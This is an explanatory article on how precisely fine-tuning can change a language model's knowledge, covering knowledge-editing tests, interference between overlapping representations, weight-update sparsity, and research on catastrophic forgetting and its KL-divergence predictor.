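# How precisely can fine-tuning control what a language model knows? Layer freezing, parameter-efficient training and model shrinking

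## What is fine-tuning, and what would targeted control mean?

Fine-tuning means training a language model further, on a much smaller set of examples, after its main training has finished. Companies do it to get a model to write in a house format, sort documents or handle a specialist task. Some also do it to change what a model knows, by updating, adding or removing a fact. Researchers and engineers disagree about whether fine-tuning can change knowledge with any precision.

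### What training changes

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine this computation, and a large model has many billions of them. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention lets the computation at one point in a text draw on earlier points, so that after "The chief executive of this company is" the model can use a company name from several sentences back. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms the result at each point separately. Both parts consist mostly of matrices of weights, which are not labelled by the fact or skill they serve.

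The weights start out as random numbers. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, the training software feeds the model passages from a very large body of text and compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next. The size of the error is the loss. For a single token it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer: about 3.9 if that probability was 0.02, about 3.0 if it was 0.05. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. These slopes together make up the gradient, and each weight takes a small step downhill:

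$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes all the weights, $L$ the loss on the current batch of text, and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the step size. Practical training methods rescale the steps, but the idea is the same. After a great many steps, the model has learned grammar, some arithmetic and many facts, without anyone entering them one by one.

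Fine-tuning repeats the same step on new examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example pairs a prompt with the answer the trainer wants, and the steps make that answer more probable. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with fifty. Fine-tuning can be imprecise because $L$ measures only the error on these examples. If a step that improves the answer about one company also spoils an answer about a river in Norway, the spoiled answer does not change the loss, and nothing pushes the weights back unless the trainer adds something that does.

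Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Freezing keeps chosen weights or whole layers fixed while the rest train as usual. Parameter-efficient methods train a small number of parameters and leave the original weights fixed. The most common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to a weight matrix.

### What counts as knowing a fact

Researchers have no settled way to read what a model knows from its internals, so they mostly ask it questions. In a closed-book test, the model must answer without a search engine or documents. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a set of 1,000 questions for this kind of test. The closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) covers only facts that do not change, such as the capital of France, or that are tied to a date, such as who was US president in 1995. This keeps the test stable but excludes facts such as who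 runs a company today, which are the kind people hope to update by fine-tuning.

One right answer is also weak evidence that a model knows a fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it. Under its definitions, a model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one setting that resembles its training text, such as completing the original Wikipedia passage. It knows the fact only if it answers each of four questions correctly more often than not. Two are phrasings of the direct question, and two are phrasings of the reverse question, whose answer is the subject of the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts tested, but could not recall 25–33% of them without working through intermediate steps. So a wrong answer after fine-tuning does not by itself show that the fact is gone from the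 weights.

A fixed list of questions can also find damage only where somebody thought to look. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) instead prompt models to state everything they know about each of 10,000 subjects, then check how much of the output is true and how much of a reference collection it covers. They built this method to compare models, but using it before and after fine-tuning could reveal losses that no question-writer had anticipated.

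### Five tests of targeted control

Suppose an invented company, Halden Foods, replaces its chief executive, Maria Lund, with Tomas Reyes after a model's pretraining has ended. An engineer fine-tunes the model on the news. Control over the change is targeted to the extent that the model then passes five tests:

1. The change takes hold. The question "Who runs Halden Foods?" now gets the answer Tomas Reyes.
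2. It carries over to paraphrases and consequences. The model also names Reyes when a user asks who is in charge at Halden, and names Halden when a user asks which company Reyes leads. If it already knew where Reyes studied, it can say where Halden's chief executive studied.
3. Unrelated facts stay as they were. Halden keeps its founder and its headquarters, and other companies keep their chief executives. This property is locality; some researchers call it specificity.
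4. General abilities survive. The model still translates, writes code and follows instructions as well as it did before.
5. The change lasts. After another round of fine-tuning, say on customer-service conversations, the answer is still Reyes.

The first three come from research on knowledge editing, which looks for ways to change chosen facts in a trained model and nothing else. That field still measures them under the names efficacy, generalization and specificity, as in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026). The formal version of the goal is short. With $\theta$ for the model before the change, $\theta'$ for the model after it and $k$ for the piece of knowledge in question, *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) puts it this way:

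$$\theta'(k) \neq \theta(k), \qquad \theta'(k') = \theta(k') \ \text{ for every } k' \neq k$$

Taken literally, the second condition is too strict, because an edit should change some facts that nobody edited directly. If Reyes now runs Halden, the answer to "Where did Halden's chief executive study?" should change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls the set of facts that should change along with an edit its ripple effect. Locality then means that everything outside the edit and its ripple effect stays the same.

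Cohen and colleagues break the idea down into six kinds of question, all within two steps of the edited fact. Four test whether the edit also changes the related facts it should: facts that follow by logic (Reyes works for Halden), facts about the new person (the university of Halden's chief executive), facts that involve the company indirectly (who heads the maker of a certain biscuit), and answers to questions that use another name for the company. The other two test whether unrelated facts stay the same. Adding someone to a list, such as Halden's board, should not remove the people already on it, and facts of a different kind, such as the founding date, should not change. When they tried three popular editing methods on five models, the methods changed the target fact well enough but often failed to change the facts that depend on it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

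A new chief executive is a fairly easy case. Moving Rome from Italy to France, an example from Cohen and colleagues, would also change which country the Colosseum is in, the local language and much else. But even the Halden update can go wrong. Lund ran the company until recently, so the answer to "Who led Halden Foods three years ago?" should still be Lund. A model that answers Reyes to every question about Halden's leadership has applied the update too broadly, and a test with only one question would miss the error.

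The last test is needed because of a problem known since the 1980s. McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, taught a neural network the sums that involve adding one, then the sums that involve adding two. Its score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials and to zero by the fifteenth, according to the review by French (1999), *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. The problem is still called both catastrophic interference and catastrophic forgetting. For Halden, the news about Reyes may displace older knowledge, and whatever the engineer trains on next may displace the news about Reyes.

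### The criticism

Devansh (2025) makes the popular form of the complaint in *Fine-Tuning LLMs is a Huge Waste of Time*, a newsletter essay he wrote after hearing of a startup that planned to keep its systems current by fine-tuning. He argues that updates do little harm early in training, because the network holds mostly noise. In an advanced model, however, most neurons (the units that the weights connect) already encode something useful, often for more than one task, so an update meant to add a fact will probably damage something else. He calls this "destructive overwriting". Instead, he recommends retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches relevant documents and puts them into the prompt, along with better prompting and adapters such as LoRA.

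His evidence is thin. The essay's only measurements compare a model before and after alignment, the further training that makes a model behave as its developers want. The original model generated customers who were about 80% male, while the aligned one generated almost only women. This large and apparently unwanted side effect shows a change in what the model tends to produce, but it does not show that the model lost any facts.

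The advice against using fine-tuning to teach facts has better support than Devansh's claim that it erases old ones. In 2023 Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted on the developer Simon Willison's blog, advised against using fine-tuning to teach knowledge because it is "less reliable for factual recall". OpenAI's guide recommends supervised fine-tuning for classification, nuanced translation, output in a set format and correcting failures to follow instructions, but doesn't mention teaching new facts. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), retrieval supplied facts better than further training on raw text did, although training on many rewordings of the same fact seemed to help. These sources address whether fine-tuning adds new facts, and a method could easily do that badly without erasing old ones. Researchers haven't given up on adding facts this way, either. In *Injecting New Knowledge into Large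 Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Mecklenburg, Lin and colleagues study it as a way to add facts from after a model's training data ends.

In a Hacker News discussion of the essay, opened by j-wang (2025), the commenter reissbaker pointed out that LoRA, one of the recommended alternatives, "*is* a kind of finetuning". Another, robrenaud, added that anyone can fold a LoRA adapter into the original weights and get a model that behaves identically, with no separate adapter. A third, xpe, defended Devansh by arguing that the adapter is separate from the base model, so an engineer can remove or swap it.

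Both sides have a point. Removing the adapter does bring the old model back, but so does keeping a copy of it before full fine-tuning, as the commenter piyh noted. Neither makes the change more precise. While the adapter is switched on, every answer comes from the old weights plus the adapter, including answers about rivers in Norway. Lorica (2026) describes a case of this going wrong in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, after speaking with Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer. The company began with fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning, and its models got better at the target tasks while other capabilities deteriorated. This is an anecdote without numbers, but it is the opposite of what Devansh's advice would predict.

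Other commenters mostly questioned how much the damage matters. The user rybosome fine-tunes models to check hardware designs and does not care whether they can still write poetry. Locality and general abilities matter for a single-purpose model only as far as its task depends on them. They matter much more for a general assistant that is supposed to learn one new fact and otherwise stay the same.

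The issue remains despite changes in the market. According to OpenAI's published timeline, its self-serve fine-tuning closed to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. But Thomson Reuters, Cursor, Cisco, Reddit and others are customising their own models, according to Lorica.

"Fine-tuning is destructive" is too loose to test as it stands. It contains at least three claims that evidence can settle separately:

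- Facts and skills share weights, so training on one changes the answers to others. If this is right, training on Reyes should measurably shift answers that have nothing to do with Halden Foods.
- The result is a loss of knowledge. This needs more than a drop in a test score, since Calderon and colleagues' results show how much a model can encode and still fail to recall.
- Freezing layers, training a small adapter or using a smaller model does not cure the problem. Devansh does not go this far: he endorses adapters and does not discuss freezing or shrinking. It is a stronger criticism than his, and its three parts could well come out differently. A fair test has to compare methods that have learned the new fact equally well, because a method that hardly changes the model will leave everything else intact and still give Maria Lund as the head of Halden Foods.

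## Why does training on one fact change others?

How much training on one question changes the answer to another depends on how similarly the network represents the two questions. A single layer is enough to show the arithmetic.

### The overlap rule

We can treat one layer's weight matrix, $W$, as a store of facts. Earlier layers turn a question into a list of numbers, the key $k$, and this layer multiplies it by $W$ to produce the answer, $Wk$. Real layers do more than this, but most of their computation consists of such multiplications.

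Suppose the layer should answer the key $k_1$ with $v$ instead of $Wk_1$. Call the gap $e = v - Wk_1$ the error, and take half its squared length as the loss, which is simpler than the loss for tokens and behaves the same way here. The gradient of this loss is $-e\,k_1^\top$, so one downhill step with learning rate $\eta$ adds

$$\Delta W = \eta \, e \, k_1^\top$$

Each entry of this matrix is one number from the error times one number from the key. Now take another key, $k_2$, that was not in the training example. Its answer moves too:

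$$\Delta W \, k_2 = \eta \, e \, (k_1 \cdot k_2)$$

The last factor is the overlap of the two keys, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. Keys at right angles have an overlap of zero, so training on one doesn't change the answer for the other. Otherwise, the untrained answer changes by the error times the overlap times the learning rate, an effect called interference.

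For a worked example, shrink the store to two weights, $w = (2, 1)$, so that each answer is a single number. Let $k_1 = (1, 0)$ be the key for "Who runs Halden Foods?" and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ the key for "Who runs Orrin Mills?", another invented company. Both answers start at 2:

$$w \cdot k_1 = 2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 = 2, \qquad w \cdot k_2 = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$$

The Halden answer should now be 5, so the error is 3. With a learning rate of 1, the step adds $3 \times (1, 0)$ and gives $w = (5, 1)$, which makes the Halden answer 5, as intended. The Orrin answer also changes, from 2 to 3.8. This shift of 1.8 is the error (3) multiplied by the overlap (0.6).

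A better update exists. Adding $(3, -2.25)$ gives $w = (5, -1.25)$, which makes the Halden answer 5 and leaves the Orrin answer at 2. In fact any update of the form $(3, b)$ corrects the Halden answer, and the training loss is zero for all of them. Gradient descent arrives at $b = 0$ because the step can only point along $k_1$. Finding $b = -2.25$ requires knowing $k_2$, and the loss has no term for $k_2$, so nothing steers training there. (Some knowledge-editing methods collect other keys in advance for this reason.)

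The update that protects Orrin changes a third answer, though. Let $k_3 = (0, 1)$ be the key for the question about a river in Norway, whose answer starts at 1. The plain training step leaves that answer at 1 because $k_1$ and $k_3$ do not overlap, but the update that protects Orrin moves it to −1.25. Two weights cannot hold three answers independently, and the same limit applies at any size. Once the keys to protect point in as many independent directions as a key has entries, every update that corrects Halden will change the answer for at least one of them.

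Overlap also lets a new fact spread to other phrasings. If $k_2$ were the key for "Who is in charge at Halden?", the move from 2 to 3.8 would be welcome, though still short of the desired 5. So two of the five tests of targeted control, carrying over to paraphrases and leaving other companies alone, both depend on overlap. An engineer wants the Halden question to have high overlap with every rewording of it and none with the Orrin question. Plain fine-tuning has to work with whatever overlaps pretraining produced.

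The rule extends from one layer to a whole language model. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula by Ren and Sutherland for how one training step on prompt $x$ with answer $y$ changes the log-probabilities of the first answer token for another prompt $x'$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \; \mathcal{A}(x') \; \mathcal{K}(x', x) \; \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

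$\mathcal{G}$ corresponds to the error and is the slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for each token. $\mathcal{K}$ corresponds to the overlap. It compares how the scores for $x'$ respond to changes in each of the model's weights with how the scores for $x$ do. In the two-weight store, $\mathcal{K}$ is $k_1 \cdot k_2$. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probability.

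This influence runs in both directions. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves a symmetry theorem for the one-step effect, which in the small example means $k_1 \cdot k_2 = k_2 \cdot k_1$. If training on Halden disturbs Orrin, later training on Orrin can disturb Halden, which affects whether the change to Halden lasts.

The overlaps also seem fairly steady. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that the similarity term stays relatively stable throughout training in an example with handwritten digits, and Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence between inputs stays roughly stable when fine-tuning language models. In principle, an engineer could therefore estimate before training which answers a new fact will disturb, but they would have to compute gradients for each prompt they wanted to check.

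### Why keys overlap in real models

Some questions overlap because they are similar in meaning. Questions about two chief executives share a topic, a grammatical form and a kind of answer, and a network that treated them as unrelated would have learned little. Similar meaning doesn't explain why a question about a company overlaps with one about a river.

The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is anything the network tracks about a text, such as "this is a company" or "this is in French", and each one corresponds to a direction in the space of internal states. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. Llama 3 8B, one of Meta's open models, represents each token between layers with 4,096 numbers, but it has some knowledge of far more than 4,096 people,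 places, companies and ideas, so the directions have to overlap.

A network can still work with overlapping features because only a few features matter at any one point in a text. Take three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. The overlap between any two is −0.5. When only the first feature is present, a readout along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the network then sets negative numbers to zero, as many do, the readout becomes 1, 0 and 0, so the overlap causes no error.

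This clean-up does not protect the weights during training. If the three directions are keys to a store, a step that raises the first answer by 3 also lowers each of the other two by 1.5. So a model can keep its facts separate enough for ordinary use without being able to update them separately.

In a large model, the accidental overlap between two keys is much smaller than 0.5. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1.6%, so one new fact hardly affects an unrelated one. But these small effects accumulate. If $n$ facts have random keys and errors of similar size, their combined effect on an unrelated answer is about $\sqrt{n/4096}$ times a single error. That factor is 0.24 for 240 facts and 0.68 for 1,920. These figures only give a sense of scale, because real keys are not random and fine-tuning examples tend to resemble one another. They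 do suggest that a single update like the one about Halden should mostly affect related facts, while a large batch of updates could also affect many unrelated ones.

### How many weights change

Critics often point to how many weights fine-tuning changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after a stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85–94% of the weights. Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model typically writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, changed 4–31.5%. The RL group also included methods that learn from ready-made pairs of better and worse answers.

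RL changed a similar share of the weights in nearly every layer and matrix, except the small normalization layers, which hardly changed. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the number of weights that change depends mainly on how close the training answers are to what the model would have written anyway, rather than on the training method. About 91% of the weights stayed the same when supervised fine-tuning used correct answers that the model had produced itself, but only about 7% did when preference training used unfamiliar answers.

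This fits the overlap rule, in which the whole step scales with the size of the error. If the Halden answer had needed to move only from 2 to 2.5, the Orrin answer would have shifted by 0.3 instead of 1.8.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) cast doubt on this count in *RL's Razor*, a study mainly about what predicts forgetting. They traced the unchanged weights in their own experiments to bfloat16, a number format that stores each weight in 16 bits, only seven of which hold its fractional digits. When they repeated the training in the 32-bit format float32, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared.

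*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains why most bfloat16 weights stay the same from one RL training step to the next. In bfloat16, a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size is lost to rounding. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008, but a typical step at the paper's RL learning rate is about 0.000003, which is about 26 times too small. In tests on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values didn't change. Standard training software keeps a float32 copy of the weights, where small changes add up until some are large enough to change the bfloat16 values.

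*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured weight changes before and after rounding in the same RL run of a 30-billion-weight model. More than 99.4% of the float32 weights changed at each update, but only about 2.4% still differed after rounding to float16, another 16-bit format. Even fewer differed in bfloat16. The result also depends on the threshold for counting a weight as changed. When Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, 96% of one model's weights were unchanged. With a threshold a thousand times smaller, 72% were.

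Rounding probably doesn't fully explain why RL leaves more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning does. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted with a test suited to bfloat16 and found 0.6–18.8% of weights unchanged after supervised fine-tuning, against 36–92% after RL. They also compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of visibly changed weights had an overlap score of 0.55–0.60, where 1 means identical sets and chance would give 0.37–0.47. They interpret this to mean that RL consistently makes its larger changes in certain places, and that rounding hides the small changes elsewhere.

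The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps, also affects how many weights change. AdamW, the usual choice, rescales the step for each weight separately. When Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues replaced it with plain gradient descent in RL (*Do We Need Adam?*, 2026), fewer than 0.5% of the weights changed, compared with roughly 8–13% under AdamW, and the models did about as well on mathematics. The original group's more recent paper, *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026), lists training data, numerical precision and the optimizer among the explanations for sparse updates.

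Researchers don't agree on how much it matters which weights change. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, in *Random Sparse Subnetworks Suffice for RLVR*, trained a randomly chosen 1% of weights and matched or beat full RL training on three models. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights that a model's own outputs were most sensitive to. Training the top 0.1% gave 85% of the gain from full training, while random sets of the same size did much worse. Either way, different sets of weights can support much the same learning, so knowing which weights changed is a poor guide to where the new knowledge is.

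An update that changes few weights isn't necessarily precise either. In the two-weight example, the step that spoiled the Orrin answer changed only the first weight, moving the pair from $(2, 1)$ to $(5, 1)$, while the update that spared Orrin changed both. The effect on other answers depends on the direction of the change relative to their keys, which a count of altered weights doesn't measure.

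### What happens when the weights go back

Supervised fine-tuning can change most of a model's weights without erasing most of what it knows. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how this training affects factual recall, then undid part of it to see which weight changes had affected recall.

The experiments used five of Meta's Llama models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion. The facts came from Wikipedia and covered 24 topics. The training questions covered ten topics about locations, such as where a person was born or where a company has its headquarters. The test questions were new questions on the same ten topics and, separately, questions on the other 14.

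Before any fine-tuning, Ye and colleagues measured how well each model already knew each fact. They wrote 21 sentence openings per topic, such as "The birthplace of this person was", and had the model complete each one ten times. They then sorted the facts into five groups by how often the completions were correct: never, up to 25% of the time, 25–50%, 50–75%, and over 75%. They fine-tuned separate copies of each model, each on facts from a single group, using training sets of different sizes and one pass through the data. The test score is the average accuracy over the five groups, so even a good model scores well below 100 because it will miss nearly all the facts it never knew.

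The Llama 3 models scored best after only 240 examples. The Llama 2 models peaked at other numbers of examples, but they also got worse beyond a certain point. The headline result is that models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than those trained on 240. However, the two sets differed both in size and in how often the model got the facts right, which was never for the 1,920 facts and 25–50% of the time for the 240. When both sets contained only facts that the model never got right, the drop for Llama 3 8B was 8.86 percentage points.

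How well the model already knew the facts mattered at least as much as how many it was trained on. In the runs that Ye and colleagues later used for resetting weights, going from 240 to 1,920 examples lowered Llama 3 8B's score by about half a point when the facts came from the 25–50% group, and raised it slightly when they came from the best-known group. At 1,920 examples, the model trained on facts it had never got right scored 12 points below the one trained on the 25–50% group. After its one pass through the data, it answered only about 17% of its own training questions correctly. Results for unknown facts matter most for targeted control, because an update like the one about Halden is by definition a fact that the model doesn't know.

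Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in the model's probabilities for the first token of each answer. They compared these probabilities before and after fine-tuning using KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. On facts that the original model knew well, the divergence fell as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples, then rose with larger sets. It rose most steeply after training on the least-known facts. Accuracy on the well-known facts dropped as the divergence rose. The overlap rule predicts this for large errors, although the experiment did not measure overlaps.

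In the last part of the study, they ranked the weights of the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B models by relative change, the size of the change divided by the weight's original size. They then reset the most-changed weights to their original values, without further training. The table gives the resulting scores on the ten location topics for the five models trained on 1,920 examples. Each column is a model, labelled by how often the original Llama 3 8B got that model's training facts right.

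| Weights reset | Never right | Up to 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 52.4 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 55.2 |
| 10% | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 60.0 | 58.2 |
| 20% | 54.8 | 58.3 | 62.2 | 58.9 | 58.7 |
| 40% | 55.4 | 22.1 | 60.0 | 6.9 | 56.5 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Resetting 20% of the weights improved all five models. The one trained on never-right facts gained almost ten points, which brought it close to the 55.3 scored by its counterpart trained on 240 examples. The models also kept most of what they had learned in training. Four of the five did slightly better on their own training questions, and the other lost about one point. On the 14 other topics, resetting 10% of the weights helped every model, but resetting 20% slightly hurt one.

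The claim that up to 90% of the weight changes were unnecessary is based on these results. The 90% is a share of the total relative change, and it comes from the 20% of weights that changed most. A weight that goes from 0.00001 to 0.00003 has a relative change of 200%, while one that goes from 0.02 to 0.021 has a change of 5%, so weights that started near zero can make up most of the total. An engineer could not reset 90% of the weights, because resetting 40% ruined two of the five models and resetting 60% ruined all of them. Even fewer weights could be reset after training on 240 examples, when resetting 20% lowered the score of the model trained on the best-known facts by more than seven points. Ye and colleagues report the resetting experiment for Llama 3 8B only.

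Even so, changing a weight does not necessarily erase a fact. Supervised fine-tuning usually alters most of a model's weights, yet after training on 1,920 examples, the Llama 3 8B models still answered 83–93% of the questions about the best-known facts. Many of the largest relative changes contributed nothing to the new answers and made old ones worse. The accuracy recovered by resetting weights doesn't show that the old answers were still in the fine-tuned model, because resetting a weight copies information back from the original. It would help whether fine-tuning had destroyed those answers or only made them harder to reach.

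## What do models forget when fine-tuned, and what predicts it?

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that have little to do with recalling facts. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, an early measurement of this, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained open models with about 1 to 7 billion weights on five writing tasks in a row, including text simplification and headline writing, then retested them on general benchmarks. LLaMA 7B's score on MMLU, an exam-style test with four options per question, fell from 37.3% to 24.1%, about the 25% expected from guessing. In the BLOOMZ family, the larger models lost more. Averaged over the five training stages, the relative drop on MMLU was 9.5% for the model with 1.1 billion weights and 18.4% for the one with 7.1 billion. But the smaller model started at 27.2%, barely above guessing, so its score had little room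 to fall.

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) ran an experiment closer to the Halden case. They trained models on 5,000 invented news passages that update facts about particular entities. Full fine-tuning raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on questions about the news from 15.5% to 40.9%. The table shows the model's scores on seven unrelated tests after pretraining, after post-training (the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant) and after fine-tuning on the news.

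| Test | After pretraining | After post-training | After the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| Hard mathematics (MATH) | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 49.5 | 53.7 | 52.3 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 42.1 | 42.9 | 38.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Multi-step stories (MuSR) | 38.1 | 39.8 | 40.7 |

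The model lost the most in the three skills that post-training had improved most. Across the seven tests, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the loss from the news training was 0.83 for this model, 0.94 and 0.98 for two others, and 0.56 for Qwen3 8B. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its pretrained state. That can't fully explain the losses, since the mathematics score ended slightly below the pretrained model's.

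Much of the damage also depended on the learning rate, which was chosen to get the best news score. A run with a lower learning rate still reached 36.3% on the news, while losing only 4 to 5 points on instructions and mathematics and none on coding. Comparing two training methods at one setting each could therefore mostly show the effect of the settings rather than the methods.

### Equal learning, unequal forgetting

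Shenfeld and colleagues designed *RL's Razor* to avoid this problem. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B on each of three tasks (mathematics, chemistry questions and calling software tools), some with supervised fine-tuning and others with RL, varying the learning rate and other settings. For supervised fine-tuning, the mathematics answers came from DeepSeek R1 and the chemistry answers from GPT-4o, both stronger models. RL rewarded the model only for correct answers.

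They then tested every copy on the new task and on six benchmarks of earlier abilities: common sense (HellaSwag and WinoGrande), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), exam knowledge (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval) and coding (HumanEval). Plotting new-task score against earlier abilities gives a set of points for each method, and a curve along the best points shows the least a model has to lose to reach a given score on the new task.

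The curve was almost flat for RL but sloped down for supervised fine-tuning, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss of earlier abilities. In chemistry and tool use, supervised models kept some of their earlier abilities at moderate scores on the new task but deteriorated quickly as their scores got high. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same difference in a robot-control model with 7 billion weights, which learned to pick up a can in simulation and was then tested on opening and closing drawers, a skill it had before the training.

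Supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry task gave the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, although the larger models started from higher scores.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than RL in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and their tests for forgetting included safety. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen family lost almost none of their ability to follow instructions after further RL.

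### KL divergence and the forgetting law

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best they found was KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$ give to each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

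It is zero if the two models agree exactly. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5. If fine-tuning moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is

$$0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51$$

If it moves them to 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence rises to 1.61. These figures are for the forward KL. Swapping the two models in the formula gives the reverse KL, which is 0.37 in the first case and 0.64 in the second. The forward KL grows without limit as the fine-tuned model's probability for an answer that the original model often gave approaches zero.

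The proposed law is that forgetting depends on the forward KL averaged over prompts from the *new* task. An engineer can measure this during training without listing everything the model might forget.

RL on a language model takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues established the law on a toy task called ParityMNIST. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. A picture of a 4 therefore has five correct answers (0, 2, 4, 6 and 8), much as a request to an assistant has many acceptable responses. They first trained the network both on this task and to recognise items of clothing, using 500 images of each. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing. The fine-tuning methods differed in which correct answers they taught. One supervised version always taught 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones,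 another taught a random choice of 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones, and RL rewarded any correct digit.

Across about 500 runs per method, forgetting plotted against forward KL fell on a single curve for RL and both supervised versions. The table compares forward KL with other candidate predictors of forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted quadratic curve accounts for.

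| Change between the original and fine-tuned network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weight change, L1 (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |
| Weight change, L2, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (greatest stretch of any input) | 0.58 |
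| Internal activations, L1 | 0.52 |
| Internal activations, L2 | 0.55 |

They didn't score the number of changed weights, which depended on rounding.

In the language models, forward KL gave an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates, noting that the errors average zero. This is weak evidence for noise, because the errors of an ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term always average zero. Something other than KL may account for part of the remaining 29% of the variance.

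The most convincing evidence for the law is an experiment in which supervised fine-tuning beat RL. For each ParityMNIST picture, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated an "oracle distribution", the mix of correct answers closest to the original network's probabilities. A network trained on answers drawn from this distribution forgot less than the RL networks at the same accuracy. Supervised training on the outputs of an RL-trained network also matched RL's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting. At least in this toy task, forgetting depends on which answers the network is taught, and supervised fine-tuning isn't inherently more destructive than RL.

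A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the original model words the right answer one way with probability 0.4 and another way with probability 0.2, and is wrong the remaining 40% of the time. Two fine-tuned versions are both right 90% of the time. The first scales up both probabilities by the same factor, to 0.6 and 0.3, which gives a forward KL of 0.31. The second has learned from a teacher who always uses the rarer wording, and now gives that wording probability 0.85 and the other 0.05. Its forward KL is 1.10, although it is no more accurate than the first.

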